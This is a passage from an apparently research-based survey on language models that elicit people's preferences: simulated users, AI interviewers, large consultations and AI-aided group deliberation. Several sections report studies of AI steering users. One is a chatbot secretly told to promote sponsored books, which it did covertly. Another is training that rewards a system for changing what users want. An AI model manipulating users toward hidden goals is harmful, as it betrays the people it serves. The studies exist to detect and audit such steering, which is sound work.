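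The interpreting model answered correctly only about 72 percent of the time, and less than 60 percent of the time if it didn't work through the courses step by step. The usual training penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the neural network gave to the answer. This penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, so a wrong answer does the most damage when the network has rightly given it a low probability. The researchers instead used a penalty with an upper limit. Its simplest form, 1 − p, rises only from 0.9 to 0.999 over the same range.

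With a language model's help, simulated students got schedules worth 19.3 percent more to them on average than they would have got from the form alone. With the usual penalty, the gain was 8.3 percent. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves in the same simulation, the gain was 14.2 percent. But about a quarter of the students did worse with the language model's help.

Soumalias and colleagues prove that with the capped penalty, the student's true values minimize the training loss as long as more than half the answers are right. But when the researchers generated answers that were right 55 percent of the time, students ended up with schedules worth 14 percent less than without any help. When 70 percent of the answers were right and the mistakes were random, the gain was 26.5 percent, which was more than the real language model achieved with slightly better accuracy. The language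 model's mistakes may do more harm because they aren't random. If a student's paragraph leaves out a dislike of early mornings, the model could misjudge every comparison that involves an early morning.

The simulation also made the task easier than it would be at a real school. Every course had unlimited places, so students never competed for them. Another language model wrote the students' paragraphs from a full list of their values, whereas people in the GATE study found that their own paragraphs covered less than they had thought.

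### Telling help from steering

An agent that helps people form preferences can also influence which ones they form. CoPref rules this out by fixing the target in advance, so the agent can only uncover what is already there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a similar simulated user in *DiscoverLLM*. This user may first want a poem about an animal, then realize after seeing one about a dog that it should be about a pet. They acknowledge that their assistant can't direct users toward new wishes, and that it would have more influence over real people with no initial direction.

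Suppose the boot seller earns more on boots with deep lugs. The agent explains lugs truthfully, describes the profitable boots in detail and says little about the others. Dana now prefers deep lugs. In CoShop, describing an item more fully counts as help.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested steering of this kind on 2,012 e-book readers. Each chose a book from a real catalog, in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the items as sponsored:

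| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Only 22 percent of the readers in the third group noticed bias. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The chat format by itself made little difference, so the danger came mainly from the instruction to persuade.

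*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, a change in what someone wants doesn't by itself show manipulation, since honest teaching changes it too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) shows why purpose matters with the example of an agent that tells someone to stand up. This is support if the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be manipulation if the agent is mainly enforcing an insurer's rules. No current framework reliably distinguishes the two.

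Varying the agent's incentives at random is probably the best test available. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, readers' tastes can't explain why 61 percent chose a sponsored book. An auditor could send a shopping agent the same request many times under different commissions and see whether its recommendations changed. Researchers can also compare an agent that has a hidden goal with a neutral one, as *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) does.

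Another test is to tell people what happened and ask again. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that any elicitation influences preferences, and that acceptable influence should, among other things, lead to values people endorse on reflection. Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar in place of their book, and around a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Those who still kept their books may have liked them or just been defending their choice. Asking about satisfaction wouldn't have revealed the steering, because people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search engine.

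An agent can steer users' preferences even without a sponsor. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that common training methods can reward a system for changing what users want. An agent trained to maximize satisfaction could learn to encourage wishes that are easy to satisfy. Even without such a reward, the choice of model matters. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked 11 language models which pieces of information were worth pursuing for a given purpose. Most pairs of models agreed only modestly, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. Two interviewers could therefore lead Dana to think about quite different things, even if both passed the incentive test.

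### Where simulated users differ from people

Real users are less cooperative than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Of the messages people wrote, 29 percent were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer details such as order numbers, and they rarely got angry. Models with greater general capability weren't reliably more realistic, and instructing one model to behave more like a person made it less realistic overall.

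An agent's success rate can also depend on which model plays the user, and it varied by up to nine percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The simulations were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent tuned on simulated users could serve those groups worse without the developers noticing.

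Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were acting out wishes from a script. Kim and colleagues came closer to the real situation. They trained models on simulated users who discover their wishes gradually, then had 75 people do writing tasks, some with a model trained this way and some with other models, without knowing which was which. Satisfaction was higher and the tasks took less time with the model trained this way. This is encouraging evidence that training on simulated users can benefit real ones, but it doesn't show whether the participants still liked their texts a week later, or had simply come to want the kind of text the model tends to write.

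## Interviews and consultations with thousands of people

A company deciding how its AI model should behave, or a city redrawing its bus routes, has to hear from many people. Until recently, this meant choosing between detailed answers and a large number of respondents. A good interviewer can find out why someone dislikes a proposal, but may only have time for a few dozen people. A web survey can reach thousands, but no one is there to ask respondents what they mean by "better service." Language models can now ask those follow-up questions and sort the answers.

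Before today's models existed, *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compared a chatbot with an ordinary web survey, using mostly open-ended questions. Half the participants talked to the chatbot and half took the survey. Across more than 5,200 written answers, those given to the chatbot were more informative, relevant, specific and clear.

### How an AI interviewer works

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) provides instructions for an AI interviewer that other researchers can adapt by changing a paragraph. The instructions give the model a role (a professor who specializes in interviewing), a topic, a fixed opening question and a limit of about 30 questions. They tell it to ask one question at a time, press for concrete examples and never hint at possible answers. As in the GATE study, the model bases each new question on its instructions and the conversation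 so far. When the topics run out or the person wants to stop, the model produces a code that closes the chat.

Suppose the city uses a model to interview Dana, and she writes that the bus is useless to her. When asked about the last time she tried to take it, she says it reached her son's school at 4:20, after the gate had closed. A planner could act on that arrival time, whereas a satisfaction score would have recorded only that she was unhappy.

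The next step is coding, which means labeling the transcripts with categories that can be counted. The interviewer can do this during the conversation, or another model can do it later. Geiecke and Jaravel had a model read one transcript at a time, answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person finds meaning in their work, and justify the answer in a sentence. Its labels correlated with those of human coders 84 percent as strongly as human coders' labels correlated with each other. Agreement between human coders is a modest standard, given how often two people disagreed about the values in the PRISM answers.

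In the largest application, 466 Americans discussed what makes life meaningful. They wrote 142 percent more words than people who answered in text boxes. They mentioned pets about as often as religion, though someone writing a list of options might leave pets out.

Geiecke and Jaravel also had sociology PhD students grade transcripts against what a top human expert could have done in a 30-minute text chat. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI interviews by voice averaged 3.9, face-to-face interviews by people 3.6, AI interviews by text 3.2, and text chats with a human interviewer 2.8. Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the exact order is uncertain. The human interviewers were also doctoral students or recent graduates, and more experienced interviewers might have done better.

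It's less clear how much tailored follow-up questions contribute. Geiecke and Jaravel discuss an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which one interviewer tailored its follow-ups and another asked everyone the same ones. People were more satisfied with the tailored interview, but their answers were no richer by several measures, so some of the gain may come from just asking people to say more. There is better evidence that the answers are informative. In a study of why people avoid the stock market, which Geiecke and Jaravel also describe, the content of AI interviews helped predict the choices people made in a survey eight months later.

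### "Did I get that right?"

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025; published in *Survey Research Methods* in 2026) tested follow-up questions and live coding in a randomized experiment. About 1,800 American adults from a market-research panel answered questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. One group took a standard survey with no follow-ups. In a second group, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked whether the category was correct. In a third, it asked people to elaborate, or to clarify an answer that seemed off topic.

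Requests to elaborate worked best on the opinion questions. People gave more specific answers and explained them more often, without repeating themselves more. But the words they added were no more distinctive than those other participants were already using. This suggests that people mostly expanded on familiar points, though word counts are a crude measure of ideas. The chatbot followed up on at least 96 percent of answers to every question.

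The burden on participants was small. The average chat took six minutes instead of three. The first request to elaborate raised the dropout rate by 2 to 3 percentage points, and later ones had no detectable effect. Ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction each got worse by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings probably understate the annoyance slightly, because people who quit never reached those questions.

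Live coding had a more serious problem. When the chatbot proposed a category, participants nearly always accepted it, even where human coders who later read a sample of the answers did not:

| Topic | Chatbot's labels that participants accepted | Labels that human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
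| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. Participants might instead have known better than the coders what they had meant, but that can't easily explain why they chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time. Coders decided that none of the categories fitted in 10 to 40 percent of cases.

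The chatbot used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which is very old by current standards, and had no examples of correctly labeled answers. A newer model would probably code answers more accurately, but it won't remove acquiescence, people's tendency to say yes. If Dana's agent asks, "So you'd like an office job?", her yes is weak evidence. The agent would learn more by offering two plausible readings of what she wrote and letting her choose, or by asking which real jobs fit.

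### Speaking and typing

*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 AI interviews in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. Spoken interviews contained 236 percent more words than typed ones, but coders found only 28 percent more themes in them. Participants rated the formats about equally for ease and for their willingness to open up, yet 55 percent said they would rather type, for comfort and privacy. Valli is head of research at Glaut, whose interviewing platform the study used, so an independent replication would be useful.

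Voice might make people more candid. *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure* (Grau, Zierau and Blohm, 2026) found that people flattered themselves less when speaking than when typing on questions about desirable traits, but the difference wasn't significant for undesirable ones.

Voice has its own faults. In the first round of a trial described in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), the AI interviewer sometimes stuttered, and sometimes it and the caller each waited silently for the other to speak. Letting people choose between speaking and typing is probably best for a consultation, even though long spoken answers are hard to compare with short typed ones.

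### What 81,000 Claude users wanted

Anthropic has run the biggest exercise of this kind so far. It first tried its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals. The tool drafts a question plan for researchers to edit, conducts the interviews, and helps analyze them (Anthropic, 2025). In December 2025, the company used a pop-up that ran for a week to invite people with Claude accounts to a 10-to-15-minute interview. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

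Everyone answered a set list of questions, with follow-ups that depended on their replies. These included what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had ever taken a step in that direction, and how its development might go against what they valued. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to a single category. Anthropic also sorted the nine categories into broader themes:

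| Main wish | Share | Broader theme |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Better work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Becoming a better person |
| Life management | 13.5% | Making room for life |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Making room for life |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Making room for life |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Fixing the world |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Better work |
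| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Becoming a better person |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making something |

Which wish ranks first depends on how finely the categories divide people's wishes. Professional excellence comes first in the table, but the three categories about making room for life total 34 percent, while the two about work total 28 percent. The participants never saw the categories, but whoever drew them up still shaped the result, much as the person who writes a ballot does.

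Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would bring them, they talked about time with their families. One office worker in Colombia had used the time saved to cook with their mother. These answers are some of the best evidence that interviews can reveal the reasons behind a request. A sorting rule that allows one wish per person counts such a worker as wanting either efficiency or free time, though they may have wanted efficiency for the sake of free time.

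People could voice any number of worries, and voiced 2.3 on average. The most common were unreliability (27 percent), jobs and the economy (22 percent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 percent). The same person often voiced both hopes and worries, which a single rating of AI would have hidden. For example, people who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it.

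Two-thirds of participants viewed AI favorably overall, but Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes before worries may have encouraged positive answers. The large sample doesn't fix this. A random sample of 80,508 people would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point on a share of 50 percent, but that calculation doesn't apply to people who chose to respond to a pop-up.

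The company's own product also asked the questions, sorted the answers and helped pick the quotations. People who distrust Anthropic had good reason to close the pop-up, and there may be many of them. In a separate study, Anthropic found that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Those who took part may have been polite to their interviewer, although some clearly weren't, and 11 percent complained that AI was too agreeable. The interviews are better evidence of what users hope for and why than of how many people share each view.

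### Asking people in seventy countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, consulted people in 70 countries about relationships between people and AI. Its head, Divya Siddarth, describes the consultations in *AI + Democracy* (2025). About 43 percent of participants would use AI for emotional support, and 25 percent accepted romantic relationships with it. Religious participants were much more opposed, and opinions varied greatly between countries.

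Siddarth's figure is compatible with Anthropic's interviews, in which only 16 percent of people brought up emotional support as a benefit, because it counts everyone who would accept something, not just those who thought to mention it. The PRISM answers about truthfulness showed a similar gap. A company that needs to know whether people would tolerate a particular feature should ask them directly.

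Siddarth concludes that different places may need different policies and that a single global average would hide those differences, but doubts that consultation does much to limit the power of whoever runs it. The Project's exercises were voluntary, and participants could not make anyone act on the results.

### Who is the public?

Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, asks whose views such exercises collect. Writing after a workshop on public feedback at the University of California, Berkeley, Dai considers users of a product, paid study participants, poll respondents, and anyone who comes forward with a report. The choice affects which concerns come up. For example, a study of users would miss a translator who lost work to AI and refuses to use it, though AI has affected that person more than most.

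The groups can also disagree sharply. In polls Emma Pierson presented at the workshop, Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Paid studies have a different bias. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is hard to know how this affects who signs up.

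Anthropic's worldwide invitation to be interviewed reached some regions much better than others. Roughly 38,000 of the interviews, nearly half the total, came from North America and Western Europe. Around 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent of the world's people. Researchers can weight answers to correct for having too few people from a region, but weighting can't capture the opinions of people there who have never used Claude.

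If coders count every worry in a transcript, someone who writes 500 fluent words will probably add to more categories than someone who writes 50 on a phone. In Anthropic's interviews, 18 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa expressed no worries about AI, compared with 8 percent in North America. The African respondents may have worried less, but they may also have written less or used a language in which the model asked less probing follow-up questions. Comparing people who wrote similar amounts, and having native speakers recode a sample in each language, would help separate these explanations.

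Follow-up questions can get more detail from people who write little, but answering them takes more effort for everybody. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, people over 60 and people on phones found the survey harder when the chatbot asked them to elaborate. Some people who struggle to write may find it easier to speak their answers. Letting a language model polish their answers is riskier, because nobody can tell afterward which ideas were theirs.

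People may also tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a human interviewer. Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some said they preferred the AI because it didn't judge them. But people who speak freely can still describe themselves inaccurately. In Anthropic's pilot, 65 percent of professionals described their use of AI as mainly collaboration, and the rest as mainly handing tasks over. In the company's records of conversations, only 47 percent of tasks were collaborative. The two samples were different, so the gap doesn't prove that people misdescribed their habits, but it is a reason to check such descriptions against behavior where possible.

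### Time, money and privacy

Anthropic's interviews, at about 12 minutes each, add up to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one human interviewer. In an AI interview with 1,000 words of instructions and 20 exchanges of 60 words, a model that rereads the conversation at every turn would process about 31,000 words, which costs well under a dollar. Paying participants is now the larger expense. At $10 to $15 an hour, a 15-minute interview costs $2.50 to $3.75, so a study of 1,000 people would cost a few thousand dollars before platform fees. The cost of careful human checking of the coding remains hard to reduce, especially in dozens of languages.

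Free text also reveals more about people than a ballot does. A colleague could identify Dana from her wish to finish by four, her trade and her son's school, even without her name. Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analyzed the 81,000 interviews, and staff reviewed quotations again before publishing them. For interviews completed after March 23, 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to combine answers with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude. It may also share the data with outside researchers or journalists, subject to participants' choices during the session. Sharing lets outsiders check the company's conclusions, but participants who know about it may hold back the personal reasons that make an interview worthwhile.

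### Answers that nobody wrote

Language models have also made it easy to answer open-ended questions without thinking. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a short survey on privacy and drones in mid-2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They estimate that fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific used a language model to write at least one answer, compared with more than 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. Nobody knows for certain who used one, and the estimates include people who only tidied up their grammar, but the difference is so large that where researchers recruit may matter more than anything in the questionnaire.

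The suspect answers were longer and more detailed than the others. Researchers often use length and detail as evidence that AI interviews work, so a participant who pastes in polished text would count as a success by those measures.

Countermeasures help only somewhat. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the use of language models but also lowered answer quality. Detection software is unreliable on short texts, and *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) concludes that researchers still need to inspect answers by hand. Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that can fill in web forms unaided, which often disclosed that they were AI and declined surveys meant for people. But anyone determined to fake answers could look for an agent that doesn't refuse.

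Survey participants usually cheat to save time, but someone who cheats in a public consultation may want to change the outcome. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California, voted 7–5 against a rule to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving some 20,000 emails opposing it. *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that one message thanked the agency's executive director for his "opposition".

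According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency then examined the emails' wording and metadata and contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent a comment. That is alarming, but five replies are too few to show how common the problem was. Even if they were a random sample, the share of senders who hadn't written could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency didn't conclude that AI had written the emails, and organized campaigns were sending officials large numbers of form letters long before language models existed.

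Officials used to be able to treat the effort of writing a letter as a rough measure of how much the writer cared about a rule. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, argues that AI can reduce this effort to zero and leave officials unable to tell what matters to the public. Agencies could verify who is writing, but demanding more personal data may discourage people with genuine concerns.

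Cabaldon has introduced a bill, SB 1159, that would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. But a comment written by AI may still express a person's own opinion. If Dana told her agent why she objected to a new bus route and it drafted her letter, an agency that ignored the letter would be ignoring her. The bill would not cover a form letter she signed without reading, even though it said less about what she wanted. It would be better to ask the named senders whether they stand by what they sent, although few may answer, since the air-quality agency got only five replies.

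## Combining many people's statements into one decision

Anthropic could report its 81,000 interviews as counts because it only wanted to know how many people held each hope or worry. But a city can't choose a bus plan just by counting mentions.

A city can't tell how many residents support a proposal until the proposal has been written. Suppose three residents write to the city. The first wants later buses, the second wants them as long as fares don't rise, and the third wants them but wants the school route fixed first. A simple count would show three people in favor of later buses, but the city would lose the second resident's support if it proposed to pay for them with higher fares, and the third's if it could afford only one change and chose later buses.

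Ballots avoid this problem because someone settles the options in advance. With free text, a method needs some way to write the options, find out who supports each one, and choose among them. Arrow's theorem limits the choosing whenever it relies on rankings, but the writing and interpreting can distort the result before any voting rule applies. Four methods divide this work differently:

| Method | Who writes the statements | Who judges them | Result |
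|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Participants | Participants vote | A map of opinion groups, and statements that all groups accept |
| Generative social choice | A language model | The model predicts people's ratings | A short list that represents opinions in proportion |
| Habermas Machine | A language model | A model predicts rankings, then participants rank | One statement for the whole group |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | A language model, from interviews | Participants judge which value is wiser | A network of values and the contexts they suit |

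### Polis

Polis is an open-source website where people post short statements about a question and vote on each other's statements. *Bridging Systems* (2023) mentions its use in consultations on digital policy in Taiwan. People agree or disagree with each statement separately, so the votes show how much support each one has. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) contrasts this with sites where people only choose the better of two statements, so the winner might still be unpopular.

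Polis arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then groups people who voted alike, without needing to analyze the statements' text. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains, a statement represents a group if its members are much more likely than everyone else to vote a certain way on it. Polis also looks for statements likely to win approval in every group, which its developers call group-informed consensus.

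This can give a different result from a simple count. Suppose 80 voters fall into a group of drivers and 20 into a group of bus riders:

| Statement | Drivers who agree | Riders who agree | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the bus lane back into a car lane | 90% | 5% | 73% |
| Repaint the crossing by the school | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The car lane wins the overall count. But multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, a simple way to score support across groups, gives the crossing 0.49 and the car lane 0.045.

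Most of the table of votes in Polis is usually empty. If 1,000 people each post one statement and vote on 40, 96 percent of the table is blank, so the software has to estimate support from a few votes. Polis also can't combine statements. If one person posts "later buses" and another posts "no fare increases," nobody can vote for later buses at the current fare until someone posts that combination. In the Recursive Public project, which Lazar and Manuali (2024) describe in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, organizers gathered priorities for AI policy through Polis and then used a language model to group and summarize the arguments.

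Statements that appeal to every group can also be too vague to be useful. One public exercise that used Polis to write rules for a chatbot produced the advice to choose the response with "the most good qualities." Few people would object to that, but it gives a chatbot almost no guidance. Widely acceptable statements can still be specific, as in the example of the crossing by the school.

### Generative social choice

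In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes the statements, so no participant needs to have posted them. The aim is a short list, or slate, that represents views in proportion to how many people hold them. For example, if a slate of three statements has to represent 12 people, it should include a statement for any four who agree.

The method matches each statement to four people. The slate fails if some group of at least four people would all rate another statement θ or higher but all rate their own matched statements below θ. A slate with no such group satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation.

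The model predicts how each person would rate a statement and drafts statements that enough people would rate highly. In each round, the procedure looks for the statement with the best fourth-highest rating among the people who don't have a match yet. It adds that statement to the slate and matches it to the four of those people who rate it highest.

Suppose 12 residents write to the city about buses. Five mainly want evening service, four are parents who want the school bus to arrive before four, and three want cheaper fares. On a scale from 0 to 6, the rounds might go like this:

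| Round | Chosen statement | Ratings from the four people matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run buses until midnight | 6, 6, 6, 6 (evening riders) |
| 2 | Get the school bus there before four | 6, 6, 5, 5 (parents) |
| 3 | Cut evening fares and add one late bus | 5 (the last evening rider), 4, 4, 4 (people who want cheaper fares) |

In the last round, three people would rate "Cut all fares" 6, but the remaining evening rider would rate it only 2, so its fourth-highest rating is 2. The compromise has a fourth-highest rating of 4, so it wins, even if nobody had suggested it. If a fourth person had wanted cheaper fares above all, that group would have been entitled to its own statement.

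This can be proved by contradiction. Suppose four people would all rate some unused statement at least 5, but all ended up with statements they rate below 5. When the round that matched the first of them began, all four were still available, so the unused statement's fourth-highest rating was at least 5. The procedure picks the statement with the best fourth-highest rating, so everyone it matched in that round must have rated the chosen statement at least 5. That includes the first of the four, which contradicts the assumption.

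This guarantee covers every possible statement, including ones nobody thought of, but only if the model drafts and predicts perfectly. It also assumes that the model can process everyone's answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can process only an eighth of the participants at a time, no procedure can guarantee proportional representation in every case without impractically many requests. Random samples are enough if people's preferences have some structure, and the sample size doesn't depend on population size. But with five statements and opinions that vary along three dimensions, their formula gives a sample on the order of 10,000 people, multiplied by an unspecified constant, so sampling might help with a national consultation but not with a town meeting.

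### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about abortion policy and rate five example statements on a seven-point scale. Participants took a median of 26 minutes. When the researchers hid one of a person's ratings, GPT-4o predicted it with an average error of 0.93 points. GPT-4o was worse at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used clustering software to form the groups and had GPT-4o draft a statement for each.

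The final slate had three statements in favor of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but support for it being legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the ratings were as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally."

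A much simpler method did nearly as well. When GPT-4o wrote five statements from the same answers in a single prompt, 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. The researchers also checked whether people would have preferred a statement from the other slate. Breaking the guarantee would take a group of 20 people with a complaint of the kind it rules out. The largest such group had five people for the main slate and nine for the simple one. The trial therefore shows that a model can represent a familiar range of opinions well, but gives only weak evidence that the elaborate procedure is worth the extra effort. Positions on abortion are well known, so a new local dispute would be a harder test.

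A fixed procedure has practical advantages over a single prompt. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini sometimes returned fewer opinions than requested, especially when the prompt called for 10 to 20.

### Sharing out words instead of statements

Suppose nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one sentence for each view misleadingly gives them equal space. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, therefore divide a limited number of words among the participants. The nine people control nine-tenths of the words, and the procedure determines how many statements to write. They also prove that a version of the guarantee holds for an imperfect model and weakens gradually as the model's errors grow.

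They tried the method on reviews of two kinds of drug, with 80 reviewers and 160 words in each test, and on suggestions that 41 people had posted on Polis for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. In Bowling Green, people's matched statements scored an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the slate from a single prompt. But GPT-4o also produced these scores, using a different prompt, and none of the people rated the results themselves. Each run took 31 to 65 minutes and used roughly 10 to 25 million input tokens (words or parts of words).

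Replacing human judges with simulated ones is becoming common. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses ratings from simulated lawmakers to compare model-written statements with press releases from six political parties on 12 legislative projects. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies proportional representation to a model's answers to users, and notes that drafting statements by generative social choice takes too many model calls for that purpose. Newer models will reduce the time and cost, but they can't show whether the people who hold the opinions would accept the result.

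### The Habermas Machine

Sometimes a group needs one statement it can adopt together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system built at Google DeepMind for this purpose. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people goes through these steps:

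1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The members rank the drafts that did best, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each member privately criticizes the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members rank those.

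The voting rule keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote. If ten drafts say almost the same thing, they don't lose to an unpopular draft just because their supporters are divided among them. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what mattered most, this simulated election turned out to contribute more than anything else to people's endorsement of the statements, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

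The 2024 study compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as the mediator. Mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The lead is modest, and the mediators were amateurs who could not revise their statements after criticism. Professional mediators might have done better.

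The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative. The paper's opening summary also reports higher ratings for perceived fairness, but the raters' scores did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

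### Changes of mind

Criticism improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might just have liked a statement more after working on it, so another experiment included some revisions that ignored the criticisms. People preferred the revisions that used the criticisms.

The groups also became less divided. On average, the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed widened by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything particular to AI.

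A group can reach agreement by neglecting the minority's views. To check for this, the researchers used software to place each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. If the majority's average position is 100 and the minority's is 0, the first statements were at about 71 and the revised ones at about 64. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, so the first statements gave them proportional weight and the revisions gave them somewhat more. However, this measures only where a statement falls between the two sides, so a vague statement could score 64 without including any of the minority's reasons. People's own positions also moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

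A final trial recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. They discussed nine issues online in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers called it a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which such assemblies normally include. The machine could not check whether the claims behind members' opinions were true.

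### Whether agreement is the right goal

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then treated agreement as evidence that deliberation had worked. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related criticism from the scholar Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) criticizes the system for giving people a secondary role in their own deliberation.

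Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement could describe a lasting disagreement and that people might endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without fully sharing its position. That is a reasonable defense of the statements, but it makes the 56 percent figure harder to interpret. Someone could have preferred a statement because it described the dispute well, because it proposed a good compromise, or because it was too vague to object to.

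*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls for AI to enhance the human and relational side of democratic participation. The members of these groups never spoke to one another, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that members missed the chance to form relationships. But writing privately also kept confident speakers from dominating the discussion.

The system saves the mediator far more time than it saves the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops, and proposes that personal AI agents deliberate for them.

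### Moral Graph Elicitation

The other methods look for statements that people support. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead tries to find the values people would come to consider wiser. It argues that averaging people's values would ignore their different situations and what they learn over time.

Moral Graph Elicitation begins with an interview conducted by GPT-4. The participant picks a difficult request that someone might make to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the answer is a slogan, GPT-4 follows up with questions about choices the participant has made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card," a titled list of the things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit.

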